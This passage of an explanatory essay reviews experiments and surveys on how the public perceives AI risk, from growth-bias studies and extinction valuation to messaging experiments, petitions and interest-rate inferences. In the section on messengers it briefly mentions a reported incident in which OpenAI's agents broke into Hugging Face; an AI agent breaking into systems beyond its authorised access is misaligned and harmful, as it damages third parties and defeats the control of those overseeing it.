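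Half of the participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans. Average agreement was 4.54 when computers were overtaking chimpanzees and 4.29 when they were overtaking humans. Among the 318 people who had chosen an annual improvement of 50 per cent or more, the averages were 4.89 and 4.31. Meikle explains the difference by saying that people mind machines outdoing them but not machines outdoing chimpanzees.

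The difference is small and could have a more mundane explanation. Being 600,000 times more intelligent than a human is a greater achievement than being 600,000 times more intelligent than a chimpanzee. Participants could have allowed for this by choosing a different starting point, but the only ratios available were 100, 1,000 and a million. Someone with no feelings about the matter could therefore have found the claim about chimpanzees easier to believe. People can also reject the result of their own assumptions without being biased. If a quick guess about annual improvement leads to an absurd figure after 50 years, it can be reasonable to conclude that the guess was wrong.

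Meikle then presented four forecasts to 639 people, with good consequences, bad consequences or none. One forecast was that by 2060 computers and robots would be able to do most tasks that humans can do today. Some participants read only this forecast, some also read that it would give people the freedom to pursue their passions, and others also read that it would create mass unemployment. Average agreement across the four forecasts was 4.16 without a consequence, 4.15 with a good one and 3.66 with a bad one.

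Dislike of the unpleasant consequence may explain why people agreed less with the forecast that included it, but that forecast also claims more. The chance that machines can do most tasks *and* cause mass unemployment can't be higher than the chance that they can do most tasks. Suppose Ruth, the accountant who distrusts chatbots, puts the chance of such machines at 60 per cent and thinks mass unemployment would follow in half of those cases. She would then give the longer statement a 30 per cent chance, so she could agree with it less without any wishful thinking.

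Logic alone doesn't explain the result, because the good consequence also made the claim longer and agreement didn't fall. But Ruth might think that such machines would almost certainly give some people more freedom, and so put the hopeful version at, say, 55 per cent. The two additions then differ in likelihood as well as pleasantness. Another pessimistic version, for instance, said that humans would no longer be permitted to drive, which would take a new law. To isolate motivated reasoning, an experimenter could tell everybody to assume that mass unemployment would follow, or that freedom would, and then ask only how likely the machines are.

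The last study, with 909 people, has the same difficulty. Participants read that computers would eventually either help humans with essentially all jobs and create widespread prosperity, or replace them and create widespread poverty. Agreement was 4.09 for the prosperity outcome and 3.48 for the poverty outcome. Meikle also varied how fast the number of affected jobs was growing. Agreement was 3.99 for the slowest growth and 3.63 for the fastest, which he counts as support for exponential growth bias. However, computers would reach this point by 4516 in the slowest version and by 2055 in the fastest. Anything that happens by 2055 has also happened by 4516, so people should find the later date at least as believable.

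Meikle had also predicted that the two biases would strengthen each other, with people resisting fast growth most when it led somewhere bad. The study found no significant interaction between them (*p* = 0.28). Meikle notes that a larger sample might have shown an effect, but a large effect would probably have appeared with 909 participants.

Six years later, Meikle and his former supervisor Bryan Bonner published *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024) in the journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, the article reports two experiments with several hundred Americans. Participants rejected the unwelcome implications of fast progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. Meikle said that because people don't want AI to surpass human intelligence, "we think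 it's not going to happen".

The university's account also contains an unintended example of the bias. It gives the value of a penny doubled 64 times as more than $184 billion, but the correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

Americans are much more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs than to create them, and a third see a high risk of extinction. This suggests that people do not generally refuse to believe unpleasant forecasts about AI. Many do expect AI to harm society more than it will harm them, which fits better with wishful thinking. Wishful thinking can also affect people who are enthusiastic about AI. An engineer with shares in an AI company, for example, has a reason to want its products to be both powerful and safe.

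### How bad people think extinction would be

People can also accept that AI might cause extinction and still give extinction less weight than some philosophers do. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) based an experiment on a scenario from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody agrees on the order, so the comparison is mainly useful for learning whether people think the step from the first outcome to the second is worse than the step from the second to the third.

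Parfit thought that the second step was much worse than the first, because it also prevents all the generations that could have followed. A little under a quarter of participants in the basic version of the experiment agreed with him. If only deaths count, the majority is right, because with eight billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills another 1.6 billion.

Other versions of the experiment suggest that people were judging by the number of deaths. When the catastrophe struck zebras, or made people infertile instead of killing them, the share who thought the final step was worse rose to a little under half. It also rose when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences. When people were told that humanity would otherwise go on to a very long and much better future, about three quarters thought the final step was worse.

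The basic pattern appeared among Americans, Britons and British students, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample, although the same team ran all the studies. It applies only partly to AI, because the experiment measured how bad people think extinction would be and can't explain why anyone thinks it unlikely. It may explain why some people are unmoved when they hear that AI is worse than every other danger because it threatens the whole future. They aren't necessarily mistaken, since someone can understand Parfit's argument and still care mainly about people who are alive now. Participants also overwhelmingly wanted to prevent extinction, and the deaths of eight billion people are reason enough for that without counting future generations.

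### The smoke-filled room

An older experiment appears often in arguments about why people don't react to AI. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let white smoke in through a wall vent. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 left to report it within six minutes. When three students who didn't know each other sat together, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups. When a student sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing, only one student in ten reported it.

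If each member of a group of three had been as likely to act as a student alone, at least one of them would have reported the smoke with a probability of

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98.

Latané and Darley thought the students were using each other's reactions to interpret the smoke. Each tried to look calm while working out whether anything was wrong, saw that the others looked calm, and concluded that nothing was. Those who stayed later explained the smoke as steam, vapour from the air conditioning or, in two cases, truth gas.

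Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this to AI in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that a fire alarm, besides informing people about a fire, lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for getting up. He expected no such signal before very powerful AI, because after each new advance respectable people could still say that it was decades away. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that people have often acted against other risks without any single event serving as an alarm.

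The smoke experiment was small, but researchers have repeated its general finding many times. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined more than 100 comparisons and found that people were on average less likely to help when others were present. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise those faster. But when Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied street-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, they found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. A victim was more likely to get help when more people were there, because even if each person is less likely to act, a crowd contains more people who might.

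This supports Yudkowsky to some extent, since the danger from AI is much less clear than a street fight and people may well look to others to interpret it. A worker unsure whether to worry will notice that her colleagues are still paying into their pensions. But some bystanders spoke up in 2026. The heads of leading AI companies had publicly called for a slowdown, the president had called the danger a hoax, and most Americans said they had followed the news about the companies' appeal. Someone who hears both the executives and the president has to decide whom to trust, which the students in the room did not have to do.

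Reporting smoke is also easy, since a student had only to walk down a corridor and tell someone who would deal with it. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who said he could do nothing to control AI, has no obvious person to tell, so his inaction doesn't show that other people's calm has reassured him. And the smoke in the experiment was harmless, but nobody could have worked out from the number of students who stayed in their seats whether the building was on fire.

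## Experiments on what changes people's minds about AI risk

After reading a few news items about AI catastrophes, people rate AI as more capable of causing one, but they don't consistently become less worried about misinformation or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists from the University of Zurich, found this in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They were testing what they call the distraction hypothesis, the complaint in a 2023 *Nature* editorial that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* lists the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg among those who have argued this.

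### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. In each survey, three groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about present harms such as biased software, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of The New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not style. They also registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose one to fit the results.

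In February, people who had read about existential risks rated AI's capability to cause them 0.28 points higher than the control group did, on a scale from 1 to 5. That is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step. In the June survey, the difference was 0.25 points on the same scale and 0.31 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Relative to the length of the scale, the second difference is only about half as large as the first, and it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

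If the distraction hypothesis is right, the same headlines should lower people's ratings of present harms. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. The *p*-values include the correction, and a value below 0.05 is significant by the usual standard.

| Rating of present harms | Survey | Difference | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
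| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences are rises, though only one is significant. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 in May, would have been significant if Hoes and Gilardi had tested nothing else. But they had registered 27 hypotheses for that survey, and even if all 27 were false, about one would be likely to pass the usual test by chance. Correcting for this raised the *p*-value to 0.051. That is not importantly different from 0.049, so the *p*-value alone is a poor reason to dismiss the fall. The June survey is a better reason for doubt, because it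 had a larger sample and showed a small rise. Weighting the two surveys equally gives a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, so the headlines may have made present harms seem slightly less important, but a large effect is unlikely.

The impact question may also be a poor measure. Participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as the impact of present harms. Few people can really think that losing control of the future would be no worse than the spread of false news, so participants may have given a high number to anything that sounded bad.

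### Attention outside the survey

Attention is limited, but people can worry more about one AI risk without worrying less about another. Someone who rates their concern about extinction at 9 out of 10 can still rate their concern about biased hiring software at 9. Critics who worry about distraction are often thinking of limited resources, such as research money, newspaper space and parliamentary committee time. A minister who can pass only one AI law this year might require safety tests for the most powerful systems and leave hiring software alone, even if every voter remained equally worried about both.

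Hoes and Gilardi did not measure money, laws or newspaper coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that their result counts against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but does not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

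The actions of governments and donors in 2023 provide mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the statement on extinction, also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs. Days later, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work that mostly concerned present harms. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four discussions of risks were mainly about extreme dangers. Nobody knows what these institutions would have done without the talk of extinction, so these examples can't settle the question.

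The experiments also tested only a small addition to what people had already read. By 2024 many participants, including those in the control group, had presumably seen headlines about AI and extinction, so the comparison measures the effect of reading five more.

### The Harvard event

People heard much more about AI risk at a public event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that systems trained on human writing might understand human values better. The audience then asked questions.

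Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the results for the 89 people, out of about 180, whose answers they could match. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power moved from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. Most people's answers didn't change, with 54 staying in the same band, 29 moving up and six moving down. The average, calculated from the middle of each band, rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

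Newcomers' estimates rose the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard "a little" about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard "a great deal", the average rose by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, although two people are too few to establish that the event made experts less worried. The groups had started with similar estimates, so a starting point near the top of the scale does not explain why no expert's estimate rose.

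The simplest explanation is that the newcomers heard arguments the experts had already taken into account. But newcomers may also be easier for any confident speaker to sway. The organisers could test this by having a similar audience spend an hour with an equally skilled sceptic. If newcomers' estimates fell by 12 points, their shift at the first event would be weak evidence about the quality of Soares's case.

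The event is weak evidence about the public, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Attendees also had to assume when answering that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised their answers. No comparison group answered twice without hearing the talk. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the paper measuring its effect. The paper acknowledges that attendees may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk, though the polling was anonymous. It treats their increased confidence as a sign that they had really revised their beliefs, but a persuasive talk with a false conclusion could also make people more confident.

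### Which arguments and messengers persuade

AI Impacts tested arguments separately. In its main poll, 500 Americans each estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or greatly reduce human power, read one short argument, and then estimated it again. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that 20 per cent raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and 65 per cent gave the same answer. The average rise was about 1.3 points. AI Impacts ran the poll out of curiosity and calls it "small and scrappy".

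The most effective arguments described familiar human processes getting out of control, such as change that comes too fast or tools that become too destructive. Arguments about AI systems as a new kind of rival were less persuasive. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out one of these in steps: people will build systems that pursue goals, will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and will make the systems so competent that they control the future. Someone who doubts any one step can reject the conclusion, which may be why such arguments persuaded fewer people.

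An appeal to expert opinion did worst of all. The text gave 5 per cent as an example of the chance of extinction that experts see, while participants' own estimates averaged 24 per cent, with a median of 11. A participant who had said 24 and trusted the experts had good reason to lower that estimate, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that people distrust experts. The numbers that campaigners cite to alarm people can reassure anyone who began with a higher estimate.

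In a small early round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments below each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 made no change. Some of those who lowered their estimates had called the argument fairly convincing. Public debate looks more like that round than like the main poll, because people who hear a warning about AI usually hear someone dismiss it too.

Expert agreement can be persuasive. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments in which messages about a scientific consensus increased support for AI. There is no scientific consensus on extinction risk from AI for such messages to cite.

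Warnings from the heads of AI companies appear to persuade only some people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they listened. In late July the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. In August the firm replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The firm reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that the danger no longer seemed like conjecture.

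National polls, by contrast, show no such jump in fear of losing control of AI. Part of the reason may be that in August the news had not reached many people, since most of the focus-group participants hadn't heard of the break-in before. The participants also heard about it from a script designed to make the danger plausible. Engagious had changed other parts of the script too, had no control group, and named no client, so its results can suggest ideas about persuasion but can't show how much effect the story itself had.

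Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, ranked 18 messages by asking 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling from sets of four. Messages about jobs came top, followed closely by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. The researchers work for a foundation, a campaign agency and a think tank, and want to mobilise the public for AI regulation. They conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

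The ranking doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because respondents had to pick a most and a least compelling message even if they found all four alarming or all four feeble. A campaign that can use only one message can use the ranking to choose it. But the ranking doesn't measure whether the last-place message changes anyone's mind, and Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines on the same theme did change some answers.

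The wording of a description of AI seems to matter less than its subject. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 718 Americans read the same content about AI in either human terms, for example that nobody knows how the systems "think", or mechanical terms. The two versions had nearly the same effect on opinion. Critics have long worried that human terms mislead the public, and they may still be right about years of exposure, since the experiment tested only one sitting.

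Another 97 people in the study read published articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety tests. It was unclear whether their views on humans losing control of AI had changed, perhaps because the questions before and after used different statements. The articles may have made people generally uneasy without changing what they thought AI could do. Public research funders in the United States and South Korea supported the study.

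### Using ChatGPT

Frequent users of AI are less worried about it, but polls can't show whether using it is the cause. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) tested this with a randomised experiment in *Rage Against the Machine?*. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 working-age British adults three tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging two opposing texts, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged about half of the participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. Canadian and Swiss research funders paid for part of the study.

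People in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. They were also 5 to 8 points more likely to think that AI would benefit people like them or that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. But they were no more or less likely to expect to lose their own jobs.

The researchers had predicted the opposite, that seeing what ChatGPT could do would make people fear for their jobs and dislike AI. The ChatGPT group expressed more support for government retraining, as predicted, and placed itself further to the left. Haslberger and his colleagues suggest that people expected to gain from AI themselves but wanted help for those who would lose. They devised this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. The shift to the left may also be smaller than it seems, because the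 question about political position came after the questions about benefits and retraining. People who had just supported more government help might have described themselves as left-wing to be consistent.

It is unclear whether the same experiment would calm people today. Everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account, though 23 per cent said they never used it. The system in the experiment helped with small tasks and left people in charge. A paralegal who watches a current AI agent finish a week of her work in an afternoon might become more frightened.

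### How large the changes are and whether they last

The figures in the table are only roughly comparable because researchers measured these effects in different ways. The table includes a 2023 study by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns to raise awareness of existential risk. According to the group's *Paper Summary*, 500 Americans and Dutch people estimated the chance of AI causing extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video about the danger, and then answered again.

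| Study | What people did | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Read five headlines | AI's capability to cause catastrophe up 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale | People who read nothing |
| AI Impacts | Read one argument | Estimated chance of catastrophe up about 1.3 points | Their own earlier answers |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Read an article or watched a video | Estimated chance of extinction up 6.8 points, from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent | Their own earlier answers |
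| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Attended a talk and discussion | Estimated chance of catastrophe up 6.4 points | Their own earlier answers |
| Haslberger and colleagues | Used ChatGPT for three tasks | 7 to 10 points fewer saw a serious threat or wanted limits | People told not to use it |

People can report more concern about AI risk after an experiment without any lasting change in what they believe. Someone who reads an article about extinction and then sees the same question again can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find, and may give that answer to be helpful, which psychologists call a demand effect. Others may treat the second question as a test of whether they read the article. The article may also have made people think more about the danger for a few minutes.

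Asking people directly whether they have changed their minds makes the problem worse. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, who advocates public outreach about AI risk, 52 per cent said they had become moderately or much more concerned after reading a three-minute article. The question practically suggests the answer, and the figure doesn't show how concerned anyone was beforehand.

As a check, AI Impacts gave some participants an argument that AI might contribute a great deal to making music, but introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, and it did better at raising estimates of the chance of catastrophe than two of the real ones. Some people were apparently responding to the introduction, or answering more or less at random.

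People also changed their estimates much more often when they used a slider than when they typed a number or chose a range, presumably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. An average rise of 1.3 points is small compared with that noise.

Researchers can reduce demand effects by giving the comparison group something that conveys the same message. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this in two experiments, one on cuts to science funding and one on attacks on satellites. Some participants worked with an AI system to write a story about how the event would disrupt their own lives, while others read an expert's account of the same issue. The writers felt closer to the risk than the readers did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 64th percentile. Since the readers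 could also guess what the researchers wanted, guessing is a less likely explanation for the difference. The effects were generally larger among people who knew less about the subject, as at Harvard. Feeling closer to the risk was associated with a clear change in policy views on satellites but only a slight one on science funding.

Nobody knows how long the changes in views of AI last, because researchers measured them in the same session as the text, talk or task. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research on other messages in which about half of the effect persisted. If that held here, the 6.8-point rise it found would shrink to about 3.4 points.

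National polls give some indirect evidence on whether alarming articles have a lasting effect. Pew's measure of concern about AI has stayed almost level since 2023, though three years of such articles should have raised it a lot if each one raised it a little and the effect lasted. The effects may fade, or reassuring messages and useful experiences with chatbots may cancel them out. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to question the same people again weeks later, without reminding them of what they had read.

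## Whether concern leads people and governments to prepare

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some Americans that AI could take over many people's jobs by 2026. These people were no more supportive than others of job retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Later evidence about voters, workers and governments shows far more concern about AI than preparation for it. There are several possible reasons for this gap.

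### A date for losing one's job

Menon and Zhang assigned 2,440 adults at random to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. One group read that this would happen by 2026, another by 2030 and another by 2060. The control group read no forecast. All participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, said how worried they were, and gave their views on several policies.

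The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that forecasts with shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for any of the policies. Together, the three groups who read a forecast were more worried about unemployment caused by technology than the control group was, but they did not want different policies.

The university's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), seems to contradict the abstract by reporting that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs. But further down it reports that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. Most likely, any forecast raised worry a little, and an earlier date added nothing measurable. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and chance could easily produce a difference of 0.11 standard deviations between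 two of them. Comparing all three forecast groups with the control group lowers that margin to about 0.09, so a small effect could be significant for the three together but not for most of them separately. The headline doesn't follow from either result, because the experiment measured how much a forecast changed people's worry, and people may already have been worried.

People who read a forecast expected automation somewhat sooner, but Menon and Zhang considered the change too small to matter. If participants read "2026" and still expected to keep their jobs for decades, the experiment shows how people respond to hearing a short timeline, but not how they would respond if they believed it. The press release suggests that the 2060 forecast raised worry most because it was the most credible. Participants who dismissed the 2026 forecast were also right, since teachers and nurses still have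 jobs.

Menon and Zhang found that even the forecasts that raised worry left people's policy views unchanged. They drew on construal-level theory, which *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Giolla and colleagues, 2026) summarises as the idea that people think more abstractly about things that seem unlikely or far away in time, in space or from themselves. On this theory, one might expect a nearer date to make job loss feel more real, and this to make people want protection from it. The finding counts against the second step in particular.

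### Petitions and political speeches

People can say they support a policy without doing anything to advance it, so Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, gave people a chance to sign a real petition. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Randomly chosen participants read one version of a statement by an invented politician. The optimistic version promised growth, new jobs and policies to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic version predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced version called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. A control group read no statement.

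In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45 per cent were willing to sign one of three petitions that matched the three statements. The table shows how the other groups differed.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
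| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | no significant change |

Across all the groups, nearly 43 per cent said they would sign, but only about 3 per cent did. Some of the others were probably just being agreeable. The procedure may also have deterred people, because the polling company allowed the link to the petition only on the survey's last screen, and they had to sign publicly on another website. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that nobody would feel conspicuous. Of those who signed, 52 per cent chose the balanced petition, 36 per cent the pessimistic one and 12 per cent the optimistic one. The researchers couldn't connect signatures with the statements people had read, so the table shows effects only on what people said they would do.

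Battiston and his colleagues think these results help to explain why AI has divided parties so little. A party gains from an issue when talking about it rouses its supporters against its opponents, but these statements mostly weakened the views people already held. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. The statements also didn't give parties a clear programme. The pessimistic statement raised general demand for intervention by 6.7 points, but support for redistribution rose by similar amounts whichever statement people read. And since nobody knows who will lose most from AI, a party can't easily tell which voters to appeal to.

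The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is stronger than its results support. The pessimistic statement did not significantly reduce willingness to sign, and it increased demand for intervention, so a politician would have lost nothing by warning about AI in this experiment. The balanced petition may also have made people look more moderate than they would in an election, where voters often must choose between two sides.

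The effects on policy views did not last. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention. About half said they had become or would become politically active on AI, but mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues.

### From warning to action

Research on natural disasters suggests one reason worried people do so little. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes the questions people tend to work through after a warning: whether the threat is real, whether they need protection from it, what they could do, which option is best and whether they must do it now. People also weigh the cost of each option, the skill it takes and whether it needs other people's cooperation. If they can't answer one of these questions, they usually look for more information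 or wait.

A good hurricane warning answers all of these questions by naming the storm, the districts in its path, the road out and the hour by which people should leave. A typical warning about AI says only that the threat is real. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who fears self-driving trucks, has already decided that the threat is real and concerns him, but he can't think of anything to do about it. The model may also explain why Menon and Zhang's dates had so little effect, since a date helps people decide whether to act now but is of little use to someone who hasn't found an action worth taking.

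Experiments on frightening messages support part of this account. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of a comparison group to about its 61st percentile. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people that they could do something effective. Messages also worked better when they recommended doing something once rather than repeatedly, so it should be easier to persuade relatives to agree on a number to ring back than to save every month.

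Tannenbaum and her colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired, whereas Witte and Allen had earlier found that fear without a remedy tends to produce denial. The newer finding suggests that warnings about AI that offer no remedy are more likely to be weak than harmful. But most of the studies concerned health, where a person can get vaccinated or stop smoking without anyone else's cooperation. A worker can't make an AI company test its systems properly, so a message about AI often has to recommend political action, whose effect is much less certain.

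### Training, job changes and savings

Fear of automation seems to affect workers' plans more than their behaviour. *Human Capital Investment and Perceived Automation Risks* (Innocenti and Golin, 2022) surveyed workers in 16 countries and found that those who feared automation more were more likely to intend to train outside their workplace. But the OECD's *Automation, Skills Use and Training* (Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018) found that workers in fully automatable jobs were less than a third as likely to have had on-the-job training in the previous year as workers in jobs that machines could not do. Employers have little reason to train people for tasks they expect to automate. Both studies predate ChatGPT. The jobs that seemed most at risk then were mainly routine, but chatbots also threaten well-educated office workers, who tend to get more training.

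Lin and Parker's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use in the Workplace* (2025) reports that in October 2024 about half of American workers had taken a class or other training in the past year. About a quarter of these, or roughly one worker in eight, had learned something about using AI. Some were probably preparing for change, while others were probably just learning a program their employer had bought. Learning to use AI also doesn't always protect a worker. A translator who becomes twice as fast with a chatbot may keep her job while a colleague loses his, but her new skill won't help her if the chatbot can later translate without her.

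Job changes are no clearer as evidence. About 3 per cent of American employees quit each month in early 2022, compared with about 2 per cent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A large move into safer occupations for fear of AI might have raised that rate, but employers were also hiring less, which makes people keep the jobs they have. Some young people may also be avoiding threatened occupations from the start, which these figures would not show.

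The Federal Reserve asks Americans each year whether they have set aside enough money to cover three months of expenses. In 2021, 59 per cent said yes. In 2024, when chatbots were common and worry about AI had risen, 55 per cent did. Between those years, prices rose quickly and many people spent their pandemic savings, so the decline suggests only that any extra saving because of AI was too small or too rare to outweigh those pressures, not that people ignored AI.

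People who save little may still believe the danger is real. A person who fears unemployment should save more, but one who expects everyone to die soon has less reason to save. Economics researchers Chow, Halperin and Mazlish collected evidence that people invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually kills by about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies also found that Americans who thought nuclear war more likely saved less during the Cold War.

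### Reading beliefs from interest rates

Chow and colleagues use the same reasoning to infer what financial markets expect from AI. If people expect to be much richer in 20 years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If they expect to be dead, they also have less reason to save. Either way, borrowers compete for scarcer savings and the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation, goes up. In its simplest form the rule is

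*r* = *ρ* + *γg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the expected growth of consumption. The term *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. Suppose that *ρ* is 1 per cent and *γ* is 1. Then growth of 2 per cent a year gives

*r* = 1 + 1 × 2 = 3 per cent,

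and growth of 20 per cent gives

*r* = 1 + 1 × 20 = 21 per cent.

Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as AI that causes economic growth of more than 30 per cent a year, which would imply a real interest rate of 31 per cent. At the end of 2022, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid 1.6 per cent. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, an investor could profit by betting that rates would rise.

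The figure of 21 per cent assumes that investors are certain of very fast growth. A small chance of such growth raises the rate much less. Suppose investors see a 10 per cent chance that growth will run at 20 per cent for 30 years and a 90 per cent chance that it will stay at 2 per cent. The yearly rate on a 30-year bond would rise only from 3 per cent to about 3.4 per cent, rather than to the 4.8 per cent that average growth of 3.8 per cent would suggest. After 30 years of 20 per cent growth, people would be about 237 times as rich, and with *γ* at 1 an extra dollar would be worth only 1/237 as much to them. The bond's payout in that future therefore adds almost nothing to its price today, so a 10 per cent chance of that future lowers the price by about 10 per cent, which is a small change in the yearly rate when spread over 30 years.

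A 10 per cent chance of extinction has nearly the same effect, because nobody would be left to collect the money. More generally, a probability *p* that a bond will be worthless to its owner after *T* years raises its yearly rate by about

−ln(1 − *p*) / *T*.

A 50 per cent chance adds 2.3 percentage points to the annual yield on a 30-year bond and 6.9 points to the yield on a ten-year one. The test is therefore good at detecting confidence that transformative AI will come within ten years, and Chow and colleagues were most emphatic that markets rejected such short timelines. But it is poor at distinguishing a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 30 years from no chance. A 10 per cent chance of extinction would still justify a lot of preparation.

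Real interest rates have risen since then. The 30-year rate averaged 2.58 per cent in December 2025 and 2.66 per cent in April 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). At an auction in August 2026 it reached 2.973 per cent, the highest for 30-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds since October 2001, as Enna (2026) reported in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*.

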